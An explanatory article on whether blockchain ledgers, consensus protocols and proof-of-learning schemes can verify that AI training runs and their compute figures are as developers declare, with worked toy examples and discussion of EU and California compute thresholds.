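# Can a Blockchain Confirm That AI Training Was Done as Declared? Consensus, Verifiable Training and Compute Accounting

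## Training steps, ledgers and compute figures

A blockchain is a record that many computers hold in identical copies, so that people who do not trust one another can still agree on its contents. The best-known one, Bitcoin's, lists payments. Some blockchains are now used for AI training projects in which strangers lend their computers, submit changes to a shared model and earn digital tokens for the work. Researchers who study AI regulation want the developer of a very large model to post fingerprints of its training run to a public record, so that a regulator could later hold the developer to them. In both cases, the record shows what somebody submitted, but does not by itself show whether a machine that nobody else controls did the computation behind it.

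### One training step

An AI model is mostly a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training exposes the model to data and adjusts these numbers a little at a time.

The smallest possible model has one weight and makes its prediction by multiplying the input by that weight. Let the weight be 1, the input 2, and the right answer (the target) 6. The model outputs 1 × 2 = 2, which is 4 too low. A common way to score the miss is to square it, which gives 16. The next thing to find is how that score would change if the weight changed slightly. This slope is the gradient, and for squared error it is

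2 × (prediction − target) × input = 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16.

The minus sign means that a larger weight would give a smaller error. How far to move depends on a setting called the learning rate, here 0.1. The rule is to subtract the learning rate times the gradient from the old weight:

1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6.

That is one training step. With a weight of 2.6, the model outputs 5.2, and the squared error has dropped from 16 to 0.64. A second step on the same example would move the weight to 2.92, and further steps would bring it closer to 3, where the error is zero.

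A step in a large run works the same way, but with hundreds of billions of weights instead of one and a gradient averaged over a batch of many examples. Most runs also use an optimizer, a more elaborate rule for turning gradients into weight changes, which keeps running averages of past gradients. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so an early error affects every later step. At intervals the developer saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and usually of the optimizer's running averages.

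### Many machines, and a false update

No single chip could finish a run of this size in a reasonable time. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. The simplest way to share the work is to give every machine a copy of the weights and its own portion of the batch. Each machine computes a gradient from its portion, the machines average their gradients, and all of them apply the same change. Other arrangements split the model, so that different machines hold different layers. Where connections are slow, as they are between volunteers on the internet, a machine may take many steps alone and send only the total change, called a pseudo-gradient. Below, "update" means any change a worker submits, whether it comes from one step or many.

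Suppose two workers share the toy model. Worker A has the example above and gets a gradient of −16. Worker B has an example with input 1 and target 3, so its correct gradient is 2 × (1 − 3) × 1 = −4. The average is −10, and the weight moves from 1 to 2. If B instead does no work and sends a zero, the average is −8 and the weight moves to 1.8.

Nothing looks wrong, because the error on both examples still falls and the next honest step moves the weight closer to 3. In a pool of a thousand workers, one lazy worker would shift the average by only about a thousandth of the difference between the true value and the false one. To catch B, someone would have to redo B's calculation, which takes about as much computation as the original. Doing that for every worker would remove the benefit of sharing out the work.

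An unusual gradient is weak evidence of cheating, because honest gradients vary considerably with the examples in each portion of the data. Even on identical data, two honest machines can disagree in the last digits, because computers round as they add and the order of the additions affects the rounding. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that standard training on graphics chips does not fix that order. A malicious worker can also use this variation to disguise small changes that steer the model in a direction its owners did not intend.

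### Hashes, commitments, Merkle roots and ledgers

Cryptography offers tools that use little compute to establish what a worker or developer submitted. The basic one is the hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, such as 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, so a hash can be used to identify a file.

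Publishing a fingerprint while keeping the file private makes a commitment. A developer who posts the hash of a dataset today can hand the dataset to an auditor next year, and the auditor can hash it again and compare. If the developer has swapped the data in the meantime, the hashes will not match. (One precaution is necessary when the committed thing is easy to guess, such as a single small number. An outsider could hash every candidate until one fits, so the committer mixes in a long random string first.)

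A training run involves a great many items, and nobody wants to hand over all of them to prove something about one. A Merkle root solves this by giving one fingerprint for the whole collection. Take eight batches of data. Hash each batch, then join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, which leaves four. Repeat to get two, and again to get one, the root. To show that a particular batch was among the eight, the developer reveals that batch and three other hashes, enough for anyone to recompute the path up to the root. For a million batches the path is only about twenty hashes long. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have a developer publish a single value before training starts:

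H( H(architecture) ‖ root(dataset) ‖ root(initial weights) )

H is the hash function, and the double bar joins strings end to end. That short string fixes the model's design, all of its data and its starting point.

A ledger can store such strings. It is a record copied across many computers, and entries can be added to it but not changed without detection. In a blockchain, each new entry includes the hash of the one before, so altering an old entry would break every link after it, and the altered copy would no longer match the others. A consensus procedure lets the computers agree on the next entry even if some of them fail or send false information. If a company kept its commitments in an ordinary database instead, it could rewrite them.

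All of these tools make later changes to the bytes detectable, but they don't establish where the bytes came from. Worker B's false zero can be hashed and placed in a Merkle tree just as easily as the correct −4. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own scheme. If the trainer produces every commitment, the trainer can also invent "internally consistent commitments for phantom computations". A ledger alone would not reveal this, so they add an outside device on the network cables that fingerprints the traffic between machines during training.

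### Training compute and the estimate C = 6ND

Regulators mostly want a simpler fact about a training run, which is its size. They measure it by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into the model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Even CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from a Washington think tank, wrongly gives the unit of the legal thresholds as operations "per second". In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second and would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. A run of 10^25 FLOP would then take about 53,000 such chips for a week, or a thousand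 for a year. Real runs need more because they never keep chips at their rated speed.

The other way to get the figure starts from the model. The standard estimate for a language model is

C = 6ND,

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (the words and word fragments that make up the training text). The six comes from counting. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total, so each parameter costs two operations per token. Working out the gradient takes about twice as much again: two operations to carry the error back through the model and two to find how the parameter itself should change.

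Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters (N) and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens (D), so the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's report gives the same figure. The formula is approximate because it omits some of the computation that relates tokens to one another. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, N should count only those. The larger problem for an outside checker is that the developer supplies both N and D.

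### The legal thresholds

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain why a government might care about a model's training compute: data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to see, while large-scale computing needs thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and a supply chain with few suppliers. More compute has also tended to mean a more capable model. Heim and Koessler still regard compute as a crude proxy for risk, and recommend it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

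Two laws now in force use it in roughly that way. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider persuades the European Commission otherwise. Providers of models with systemic risk have extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these obligations began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained powers to enforce them, including by fines, a year later. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Enforcement has begun. The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

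California's law, SB 53, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Its obligations took effect on 1 January 2026, and the National Law Review confirms that they are in force. Llama 3.1 would be well above the European threshold but only a little over a third of the way to the Californian one. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on the most powerful models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). There is currently no such federal threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set one, also at 10^26, but the order was revoked in 2025.

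In both the EU and California, the developer supplies the compute figure. A European provider must notify the Commission within two weeks that its model has passed the compute threshold or will pass it. The provider calculates the figure from chip usage or the model's design, and it should be accurate to within 30% under the Commission's guidelines, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The AI Office can demand documentation of the computing resources, but the provider also writes that documentation.

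California requires even less. SB 53's transparency report must give a model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but the list in the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes no compute figure. Shortly after the law passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had to rely on outside analysts' estimates to say which models exceeded its compute threshold. The legislature seems to have seen the problem. From January 2027 a state department must review the law's definitions every year, aiming for ones "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". In November 2026 the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) went further and recommended mandatory independent testing and verification at every stage, including training, but no part of that recommendation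 is law so far.

### Four claims about a training run

Somebody who receives a record of a training run may be tempted to treat it as good or bad evidence as a whole. It is safer to ask which of these claims the record supports:

1. The ledger holds this update, unaltered since its submission.
2. The update is the correct result of the declared inputs and procedure.
3. The run used the stated amount of compute.
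4. The record leaves out nothing relevant.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) makes similar distinctions. It lists verifying training data, verifying computing workloads and "proof of learning" (evidence that a model came from a particular training process) as separate unsolved problems.

Suppose a ledger entry for the toy model states that a worker took a weight of 1, an input of 2, a target of 6 and a learning rate of 0.1, and returned 2.6. Anyone with a copy of the ledger can see that the entry is there, but checking that 2.6 is right takes a calculation. That calculation is trivial here but takes a great deal of computing for a model with 405 billion weights.

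A worker that submits the correct update, 2.6, may have copied it from a neighbour without doing the computation, or run the step five times on a faulty machine and used five times the declared compute. The update is the same in each case, so a correct one is weak evidence of how much compute was used. Heim and Koessler are more hopeful, since a cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and could confirm the total without learning the customer's secrets. That seems right for rented chips, though the total only sets an upper limit on the work and doesn't show what the work was. A developer with its own data centre has no cloud company to confirm its total.

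The starting weight, which the entry gives as 1, could be the result of a month of undeclared earlier training, even if every calculation from there is correct. Checking the entry more carefully would not reveal this, because any trace of that training would be in the chips that did the work or the electricity they used.

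## What consensus establishes about a recorded update

The computers that hold a ledger keep a recorded update unaltered by following a consensus protocol. Computer scientists worked out the limits of such protocols around 1980, decades before Bitcoin. NASA and the US missile-defence programme funded the early work, which was about computers that must all act on the same sensor reading even if one is faulty.

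### Four machines and one liar

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, posed the problem for n machines that exchange two-party messages. Each machine holds a private value, and up to m of the machines are faulty. A faulty machine may send anything, including different values to different recipients. The honest machines (meaning only that they follow the protocol) must end up with identical lists of every machine's value, and the entry for each honest machine must be the private value it holds.

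With four machines, one of them faulty, two rounds of messages are enough for the honest machines to agree. Suppose a dishonest worker W reports the result of a training step to three honest nodes, sending 2.6 to P and R but 1.9 to Q. In the second round, each node passes on what it received. P now holds 2.6, 1.9 and 2.6, and Q and R hold the same three numbers in a different order. Each takes the majority value, so all three record 2.6. They would all have recorded 1.9 if W had sent it to two of them, or a blank if W had sent three different numbers, because there would have been no majority.

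The method fails with three machines. Suppose P receives 2.6 from W, and Q reports having received 1.9. P cannot tell whether W sent two different values or Q is misreporting. Pease and colleagues proved that agreement is possible only if n ≥ 3m + 1, however many rounds of messages the machines exchange. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) retold the result as a story about generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on whether to attack a city. Computer scientists have since used "Byzantine" to describe machines that may misbehave in any way.

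With digital signatures, Q can no longer misreport a value that W has signed. If messages also arrive within a known time, the problem can be solved for any number of faulty machines. The internet doesn't guarantee such a time limit. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1984) covers networks where messages may be late or lost for a while. In these networks the earlier limit applies again, and fewer than a third of the machines may be Byzantine, with or without signatures.

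If up to 33 of 100 nodes may be dishonest, the protocol cannot wait for more than 67 votes, because those 33 may never answer. Any two groups of 67 have at least 34 nodes in common, at least one of them honest. An honest node does not vote for two conflicting entries, so two conflicting entries can never both collect 67 votes. With 34 dishonest nodes, the protocol could wait for only 66 votes. Two groups of 66 might have only 32 nodes in common, and all of those could be dishonest.

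Dwork and colleagues require three properties of a correct protocol, which later writers usually call agreement, liveness and validity. Agreement means that no two honest nodes decide differently, even while the network is unreliable. Liveness means that every honest node eventually decides, though it may have to wait until messages arrive on time again. Validity, in its basic form, means that if every node starts with the same value, they decide on that value.

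In a closed network, the "third" is a third of a list of named machines, but in an open one, counting machines is worthless because a single person can set up a thousand of them. Li and Dahmani (2023), in *Can Blockchains Reliably Train Machine Learning Models?*, prove that a training network which admits validators for free cannot guarantee both agreement and progress if an adversary can split the network in two for long enough. They therefore require validators to deposit money. If votes are weighted by deposit, the assumption becomes that dishonest parties hold less than a third of the deposited money. This is a claim about wealth and motives, which nobody can check from the ledger.

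### What "validity" covers

In the Byzantine generals problem, validity means that if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent. *On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit and colleagues, 2023) defines such conditions more generally, as rules for which decisions are admissible given what the honest nodes proposed. These conditions compare the recorded value with a proposal and don't cover how the proposer arrived at it, so a valid result can still be wrong.

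Suppose W posts two entries for the toy training step, with the same declared inputs. One gives the correct result, 2.6, and the other gives 1.9, a number W made up. Both are correctly signed. The nodes agree on each entry, and afterwards nobody can alter either. If W sends 1.9 to every node, W has followed the protocol, and validity requires the honest nodes to record 1.9. Pease and colleagues note that the entries for faulty machines "may be arbitrary", provided that all honest machines record the same ones.

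Lamport and colleagues warn that "a faulty input device may provide meaningless input values", and that their solution can only make every processor use the same value. For missile defence, they recommend using several radars. Blockchain developers later met the same difficulty and called it the oracle problem. For example, a contract that pays out on a share price depends on whoever reports the price. A training update computed away from the ledger is also a report of this kind, but anyone who has the inputs to the training step can check it by redoing the arithmetic, whereas checking a share price requires information from outside.

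### Blockchains that recompute

Some blockchains check that a value is valid before agreeing on it. In *Secure and Efficient Asynchronous Broadcast Protocols* (2001), Cachin, Kursawe and colleagues noticed that earlier protocols could settle on values that the application didn't allow, and added a condition called external validity. Every node knows a test Q that a computer can run quickly, and honest nodes decide on a value v only if Q(v) is true. The simplest way to meet this condition, according to *Quick Order Fairness* (2021), is for each node to run the test on every proposed value. *Byzantine Agreement with Less Communication* (2021) explains that in a payment blockchain, the test includes checking that signatures are valid and that no coin is spent twice.

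Ethereum is a blockchain that runs small programs called smart contracts. Its validators re-execute every transaction, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Scaling Ethereum Without Compromise*. If the toy step were written as a smart contract, each node would redo the arithmetic and reject a block that gave the answer as 1.9. If enough of the validators are honest, the entry then shows that the update follows from its declared inputs, though not that the inputs are what they should be. So a blockchain can confirm a training step, provided that its nodes carry out the step themselves.

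Blockchain nodes can't recompute every training update for a large model. The 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, not counting the optimizer's running averages, and every node would need both at every step. Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026) estimate in *Game of Coding* that consensus overhead cuts a blockchain's net computing power to roughly that of one desktop computer.

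Even a small language model can take longer to answer a request than a blockchain takes to add a block. *A Blockchain-based Platform for Reliable Inference and Training of Large-Scale Models* (Park, Lee and Moon, 2023) reports that GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, took 18.5 seconds on average and up to 51 seconds to answer a request on one RTX 3090 graphics card. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. The paper also simulates a blockchain that waits for the model each time a transaction calls it. When about 6% of transactions did so, throughput fell to one task per second, from about a thousand without the model. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as answering, by the count behind C = 6ND.

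Re-execution also multiplies the compute required by the number of nodes, including any added to make the network more trustworthy. Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A thousand nodes that each repeated every step would need 3.8 × 10^28 FLOP in total.

Rounding is another problem. Ethereum's contracts avoid it by calculating in whole numbers, but training uses floating-point numbers, where the order of additions can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Those two results have completely different hashes, so comparing hashes would mark one of two honest nodes as a cheat. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues raise this objection to schemes in which outsiders dispute a result by comparing hashes. Developers can avoid the problem by fixing the order of every operation or by accepting answers within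 a tolerance, but both remedies have drawbacks.

Designers of training networks therefore move the training off the blockchain and record a hash. In BRAIN, Park and colleagues' system, the ledger entry for a proposed update contains a hash of the new weights, and nodes fetch the actual weights over another network. Li and Dahmani also identify models by hash. A node can still check that the file matches the hash and that the signature is valid, but it no longer checks whether the training step produces that file.

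Ethereum's own developers would like nodes to stop re-executing everything, even for ordinary transactions. *EIP-8025* (frisitano and jsign, 2026) proposes optional cryptographic proofs that would let a node check a block without re-executing it. According to the Ethereum Foundation, checking such a proof takes about as long for a large block as for one a tenth of its size. Producing a comparable proof for a training step is much harder.

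### Repeating the training in a committee

If one machine is too few to trust and every machine is too many to pay for, a handful might do. Lamport and colleagues wrote that, short of intrinsically reliable circuits, the only way they knew to build a reliable computer was to have several processors compute the same result and take a majority vote. Krzywiecki and Wechta (2025), in *Proof of Training*, designed a blockchain around this idea. (Li and Dahmani use the same name for a design in which validators score finished models instead.)

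In Krzywiecki and Wechta's scheme, a client posts a model, a dataset cut into batches, a random seed, a payment and the number of confirmations it wants. A node picks a training stage, downloads the current weights and the next batch, trains the model and publishes a signed declaration containing the hash of the new weights. Once enough declarations are published, a node that did the same training can gather them into a block.

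An idle node could copy another node's hash. To prevent this, each declaration must also commit to a "training secret", which the node builds from the error on each example. Ordinary training averages these errors and discards the individual values, so nobody can recover them from the old and new weights. If the examples of workers A and B from the toy model form one batch, the squared errors at a weight of 1 are 16 and 4, and the secret is H(4 ‖ H(16)). The declaration contains only a hash of the secret joined to a random string, and the secret becomes public when a node builds the block.

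This stops plain copying, but a lazy node could still skip about two-thirds of the work where a stage consists of a single update. The errors are available as soon as the model has made its predictions, which takes only about two of the six operations per parameter. The node could work out the errors and then copy the published hash of the new weights. Nodes could also share the secret privately. Krzywiecki and Wechta rely on deposits to make that infeasible. Deposits limit how many declarations one party can afford, but two depositors who trust each other could still share one computation.

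Suppose, though, that every honest member really does the work. Let a third of a large pool be dishonest, which is about the most that the ledger itself can tolerate, and let the protocol draw seven nodes at random. The chance that at least four of the seven are dishonest is

(35 × 2³ + 21 × 2² + 7 × 2 + 1) / 3⁷ = 379 / 2,187 ≈ 17%.

A committee like that can certify 1.9 if its dishonest members coordinate. If a fresh committee is drawn for each of a hundred steps, at least one such committee is practically certain. The chance of drawing one falls slowly as committees grow, to 5.6% with 21 members and 0.7% with 51. Full checking by seven nodes takes seven times the compute of the step, and full checking by 51 nodes takes 51 times.

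The client could require more than a bare majority. That makes it harder to pass a false update, but it also lets a few dishonest members hold up a true one.

| Votes required out of 7 | Chance that dishonest members can pass a false update | Chance that they can block a true one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 17% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 43% |
| 6 | 0.7% | 74% |
| 7 | 0.05% | 94% |

An honest majority can also be wrong. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes voters who follow every rule of the protocol and still certify a bad result because they share the same flaw. The paper is about AI agents that approve changes to computer systems, but it draws on Knight and Leveson's older finding that separately written versions of a program can fail together. Repeated training is more exposed to shared errors, because Krzywiecki and Wechta need every node to run the same software version with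 the same seed for the results to match. A bug in that version would produce seven identical wrong answers. The client should call them wrong only if the declared procedure was the mathematics rather than the software.

### Voting without checking

Park and colleagues considered having a committee repeat the training but decided that it would take too much computation. In BRAIN, committee members instead score the new model on their own test data, and the ledger takes the median score. Li and Dahmani's validators also score models. Scoring takes far less computation than repeating the training, but it measures how good a model is without showing how it was trained.

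Any check costs something, however, and a voter who earns a fee per vote can save that cost by approving without looking. This is the verifier's dilemma. Let r be the fee, c the cost of checking and q the share of updates that are false. Let d be the deposit that a voter loses for approving an update that the rest of the committee rejects. A voter who checks earns r − c. A voter who approves everything earns r on the true updates and loses d on the false ones, or (1 − q)r − qd on average. Checking therefore pays only if

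c < q(r + d).

If checking costs 1, the fee is 2 and one update in a hundred is false, the deposit must exceed 98 to make checking worthwhile. If only one in a thousand is false, it must exceed 998. Effective checking discourages cheating, but as false updates become rarer, checking becomes less worthwhile. Members risk their deposits only if others check, so if they all approve blindly, no one loses a deposit.

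*AIArena* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform where validators score submitted models. It pays a validator more the closer its scores are to the deposit-weighted average of all validators' scores. This can unintentionally encourage validators to guess the average, since a correct guess would earn full pay without running any models. Over about seven months on a test network, 1,051 validators made 2.2 million submissions, but this total does not show how many involved an actual evaluation.

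In BRAIN, each member first publishes a hash of its answer, its address and a random number, and reveals the answer only after everybody has voted. This prevents members from copying answers from the public record, but they can still guess. When the question is whether to approve an update, "yes" may be right 99 times out of 100. A network could plant false updates to raise q, but it would then be paying members to check worthless updates.

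### Averages that resist outliers

A network can also protect the model without judging individual updates. Suppose five workers return gradients of −16, −15, −13, −4 and 1,000 for the toy weight. The plain average is 190.4, which at a learning rate of 0.1 would move the weight from 1 to about −18. The median is −13, which would move it to a sensible 2.3. In a large model, a coordinator can take the median separately for each weight, or drop the extreme values and average the rest. Researchers call such methods Byzantine-robust aggregation. As long as most workers are honest, the median for any one weight lies within the range of the honest values, whatever the others send.

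The median gives useful protection but very weak evidence of work. If the fifth worker copies −13 from a neighbour, the median is still −13, and nobody can tell from the result that the worker did no computation. The honest worker who returned −4, perhaps because of unusual data, looks more suspicious than the copier. A patient attacker could also stay inside the range and push the median in the same direction at every step without standing out. For example, the fifth worker could move the median to −15 by sending −16.

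Akbari Nodehi and colleagues note that decentralised networks usually pay for accepted answers, so a dishonest node has a reason to avoid rejection. They use this incentive to show that a network can have some chance of recovering a usable answer even when most nodes are dishonest. That may be enough for someone who wants a working model, but it does not establish who computed what, which matters to someone judging a training record.

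### What the ledger adds

The ledger still provides several things that the later checks depend on, starting with order. If two workers submit the same weights, everyone can see who submitted them first, and each training step has a fixed place in the sequence.

Consensus also lets participants in Li and Dahmani's protocol, who share no trusted clock, measure time by counting blocks. A hash in a block shows that the file existed by the time the block was added, but the file could be years older. To establish an earliest date, the training run would have to use something nobody could have known before that date, such as a random seed taken from a recent block, and somebody would have to verify that the run used it.

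Because the nodes agree on a single version of the record, a developer cannot show a regulator one set of checkpoint hashes and a customer another.

Because participants agree on what was recorded and in what order, a protocol can require a commitment before issuing a challenge. In Li and Dahmani's design, trainers commit to their models before the test data is released, so they cannot train on it. An auditor who plans to replay only a few steps of a long run needs the same precaution, because a developer who knew in advance which steps would be checked could do those honestly and invent the rest. Once the checkpoints are on the ledger, the developer can no longer change them to suit the auditor's choice.

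The auditor's choice must be random, and neither side should control it. BRAIN chooses committees this way. Each node combines its private key with a shared seed to produce a random-looking number and a proof that the node did not make the number up. If the number is below a threshold, the node is on the committee. Outsiders cannot tell who is on it until the members come forward, which makes bribery harder.

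Finally, a smart contract can hold deposits and confiscate them without a court, but establishing that 1.9 was wrong still takes a recomputation, a proof or a procedure for settling disputes.

### When a signed log is enough

Much of this is possible without a blockchain. A developer can sign each commitment and send it to a regulator, who stores it with the date of receipt. If the developer signs two different versions of the same entry, recipients of the two versions can prove it by comparing copies. Pease and colleagues used the same property of signatures to remove the one-third limit. The regulator can randomly select the steps to replay after the commitments arrive, and fines can replace deposits.

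The European and Californian laws apply to known companies that answer to a known authority, and for these companies a signed log would probably work as well as a blockchain and cost much less. Its one weakness is that the developer and the regulator could together replace an old entry. Copies held by one or two outside auditors would expose the change if somebody compared them.

A shared ledger is worthwhile when the parties would not accept any single record-keeper. This is true of strangers who train a model together for automatic payment, and of rival governments that have agreed to limit their training runs and want to hold each other to the agreement. The governments would not need tokens or open membership, since they know who the parties are. If at most one party might cheat, four servers, each controlled by a different party, would be enough to keep the record.

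## Blockchain networks that reward training work

Deposits are one way to stop a single person from posing as a thousand nodes. Bitcoin uses another, called proof of work. Its nodes, or miners, compete to add the next block by trying one number after another until the block's hash falls below a target. Nobody knows a faster method than guessing, so a miner's chance of winning depends on how many hashes it can compute, and extra identities don't help. Anyone can check a winning number with a single hash. The drawback is that the hashes have no other use, and *SEDULity* (Cao, Doger and Ulukus, 2025) compares Bitcoin's electricity consumption to Poland's.

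Training also takes a great deal of computation, and its results are useful. Several groups have therefore proposed "proof of useful work", in which training, or the arithmetic inside it, replaces the hashing. Other networks use a different method to choose who adds a block, and pay tokens for updates that improve a shared model. Both kinds of network leave records that look like evidence of a training run, but it is easy to overestimate what those records prove.

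### Mining with matrix multiplication

To get one entry in the product of two matrices, or grids of numbers, a computer multiplies each number in a row of the first by the matching number in a column of the second, then adds up the results. Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein (2025), in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, estimate that matrix multiplication makes up at least half of the computing load in training, and often 70–80%. They propose a way to use this multiplication for mining.

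The miner chooses which matrices to multiply, so a company could mine with the multiplications that its own training run needs. This choice makes the work useful, but it also invites cheating. If hashing the product of any two matrices could win a block, a miner would pick matrices full of zeros and skip the work. In 2019 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, judged that a proof of useful work was "probably not feasible".

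Komargodski and colleagues get round the zeros by adding noise. The miner has two matrices, A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and a seed that nobody could have known before the latest block. Hashing the seed together with A and B produces two noise matrices, E and F. The miner must then compute

(A + E) × (B + F).

If E and F were completely random, this would be hard work whatever A and B were. But a miner who wants the true product, AB, would then have to subtract A × F + E × (B + F) to remove the noise, which takes two more full multiplications. An honest miner would do three multiplications for each attempt at a block, while a cheat who doesn't care about AB would do one.

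The noise matrices E and F are therefore low-rank, meaning that each is the product of an n × r matrix and an r × n matrix, where r is much smaller than n. Removing this noise takes on the order of n²r operations, compared with n³ for the full multiplication.

Unfortunately, this brings the zeros back. If A and B are zero, the miner only has to multiply E by F, and their special form allows a shortcut. Take n = 2 and r = 1. Let E be the column (1, 2) times the row (1, 3), and F the column (2, 1) times the row (1, 1):

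E = [1 3; 2 6], F = [2 2; 1 1], E × F = [5 5; 10 10].

A computer that multiplies E and F in the ordinary way first gets [2 2; 4 4] and then adds [3 3; 6 6]. A cheat can multiply the row (1, 3) by the column (2, 1), which gives 5, and fill in the whole answer from that number without computing the intermediate matrix [2 2; 4 4].

The miner has to hash all the intermediate results, and wins the block if that hash is below the target. For matrices of realistic size, the intermediate results are r × r matrices. Komargodski and colleagues conjecture that nobody can produce all of them noticeably faster than by doing the multiplication. The security of the scheme depends on this conjecture, which they support with arguments but do not prove.

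Adding and removing the noise takes six thin multiplications, which together require about 6r/n of the work of the main one. With an r of 64 and matrices of 40,000 rows, the size Komargodski and colleagues mention for the largest ones in language models, the extra work is about 1%, not counting the hashing. To check a winning block, a node takes A and B, regenerates the noise and repeats the whole multiplication. This is as much work as the miner did, but nodes only do it for winning attempts.

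A valid block shows only that somebody multiplied two matrices of a certain size after the previous block appeared. In the protocol by Komargodski and colleagues, multiplying matrices of zeros is as hard as multiplying any others. They list this as a strength, and it is one for mining, because miners gain nothing by choosing easy inputs. But somebody judging a training record cannot tell from the block whether the matrices came from a training run or a weather model, or were filled with zeros.

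The scheme does better on the third claim, the amount of compute. Multiplying two 40,000 × 40,000 matrices takes about 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP. If one attempt in a million wins, each block represents about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP on average, and a miner with 100 blocks has probably done around 1.3 × 10^22, give or take 10%. This estimate doesn't depend on trusting the miner, but it covers only multiplications run through the protocol. A developer could raise it by multiplying zeros, or keep it low by switching mining off during part of the training run.

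Two practical problems make this protocol hard to use for training. It assumes exact whole-number arithmetic, but most training uses floating-point numbers, so adding noise and then subtracting it leaves rounding errors. In the basic version, a winning miner must also publish A and B, which could include the model's weights in a training run.

### Mining with the training itself

Blockchain researchers usually use "proof-of-learning" for designs in which miners earn the right to add blocks by training models. (The name also refers to a separate 2021 scheme in which a developer keeps a log of checkpoints as evidence of having trained a model.) Many of the blockchain designs are contests in which the miner who produces the best model, or the first model that is good enough, adds the block. Cao and colleagues point out that if five equally powerful miners train on the same task, four-fifths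 of the work is redundant. The chain is also easier to attack, because an attacker building a rival chain only has to be faster than one miner, rather than all five combined.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol that checks the training itself instead of the finished model. The protocol hashes the previous block together with the miner's identity to get a random seed, which fixes the order of the training data. A miner cannot submit an old model or somebody else's, because those runs would have used other seeds. The miner divides the run into stages and posts a hash of the weights after each one. A verifier then picks a few stages at random, asks for the weights before and after each, trains those stages again, and checks that the results match what the miner committed to.

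Zhao and colleagues aim for what they call incentive security, meaning that cheating should not pay, even if some cheats go uncaught. Suppose that training costs the miner 1, the reward is 2, and the verifier checks a single stage. A miner who skips a tenth of the stages saves 0.1. But the verifier has a one in ten chance of picking a skipped stage, and the miner then loses the reward, for an average loss of 0.2. A miner who only wants money will therefore train every stage, even without a fine for cheating.

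This is a good argument for a network that hands out thousands of tasks and can tolerate an occasional fake. It is much weaker as evidence about one particular run, because a miner who skipped a tenth of the stages would still pass nine times out of ten. The calculation also leaves out any outside gain to the miner. If passing off the false run were worth another 5, perhaps because it conceals what data really went into the model, cheating would bring in about 1.5 on average, compared with 1 for honest training, even if the verifier checked ten stages. A developer who wants to hide something from a regulator has such an outside interest almost by definition. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that miners may have outside interests and suggest adding methods that look for anomalies in the training.

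To give verifiers a reason to check, Zhao and colleagues have the miner plant harmless variations in the run instead of false updates. In their tests, the miner secretly trained 20% of the stages with one of two alternative seeds, and verifiers earned a reward for each one they correctly identified. Every stage is still real training, so no computation is wasted. However, a cheat can claim that a faked stage was one of these variations, and an honest verifier will then agree half the time by chance.

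The tests used two small image-recognition models and runs of 1,000 stages. Five verifiers each checked 50 stages of an honest run, which took each of them 6.1% of the training time, or about 31% in total. For large models, moving the data would be harder than the computation. Checking a stage requires the weights from before and after it, which for Llama 3.1 would total 1.6 terabytes, so 50 stages would require about 80 terabytes.

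Cao and colleagues' SEDULity builds on this design and gives each miner a different task. Before each training stage, the miner drafts a block, and the draft's hash sets the order of the training data for that stage. After the stage, the miner hashes the new weights together with the previous block's hash. If this hash is below a target, the draft becomes a valid block. All the other miners then download the data and the starting weights, rerun the stage and reject the block if their result differs.

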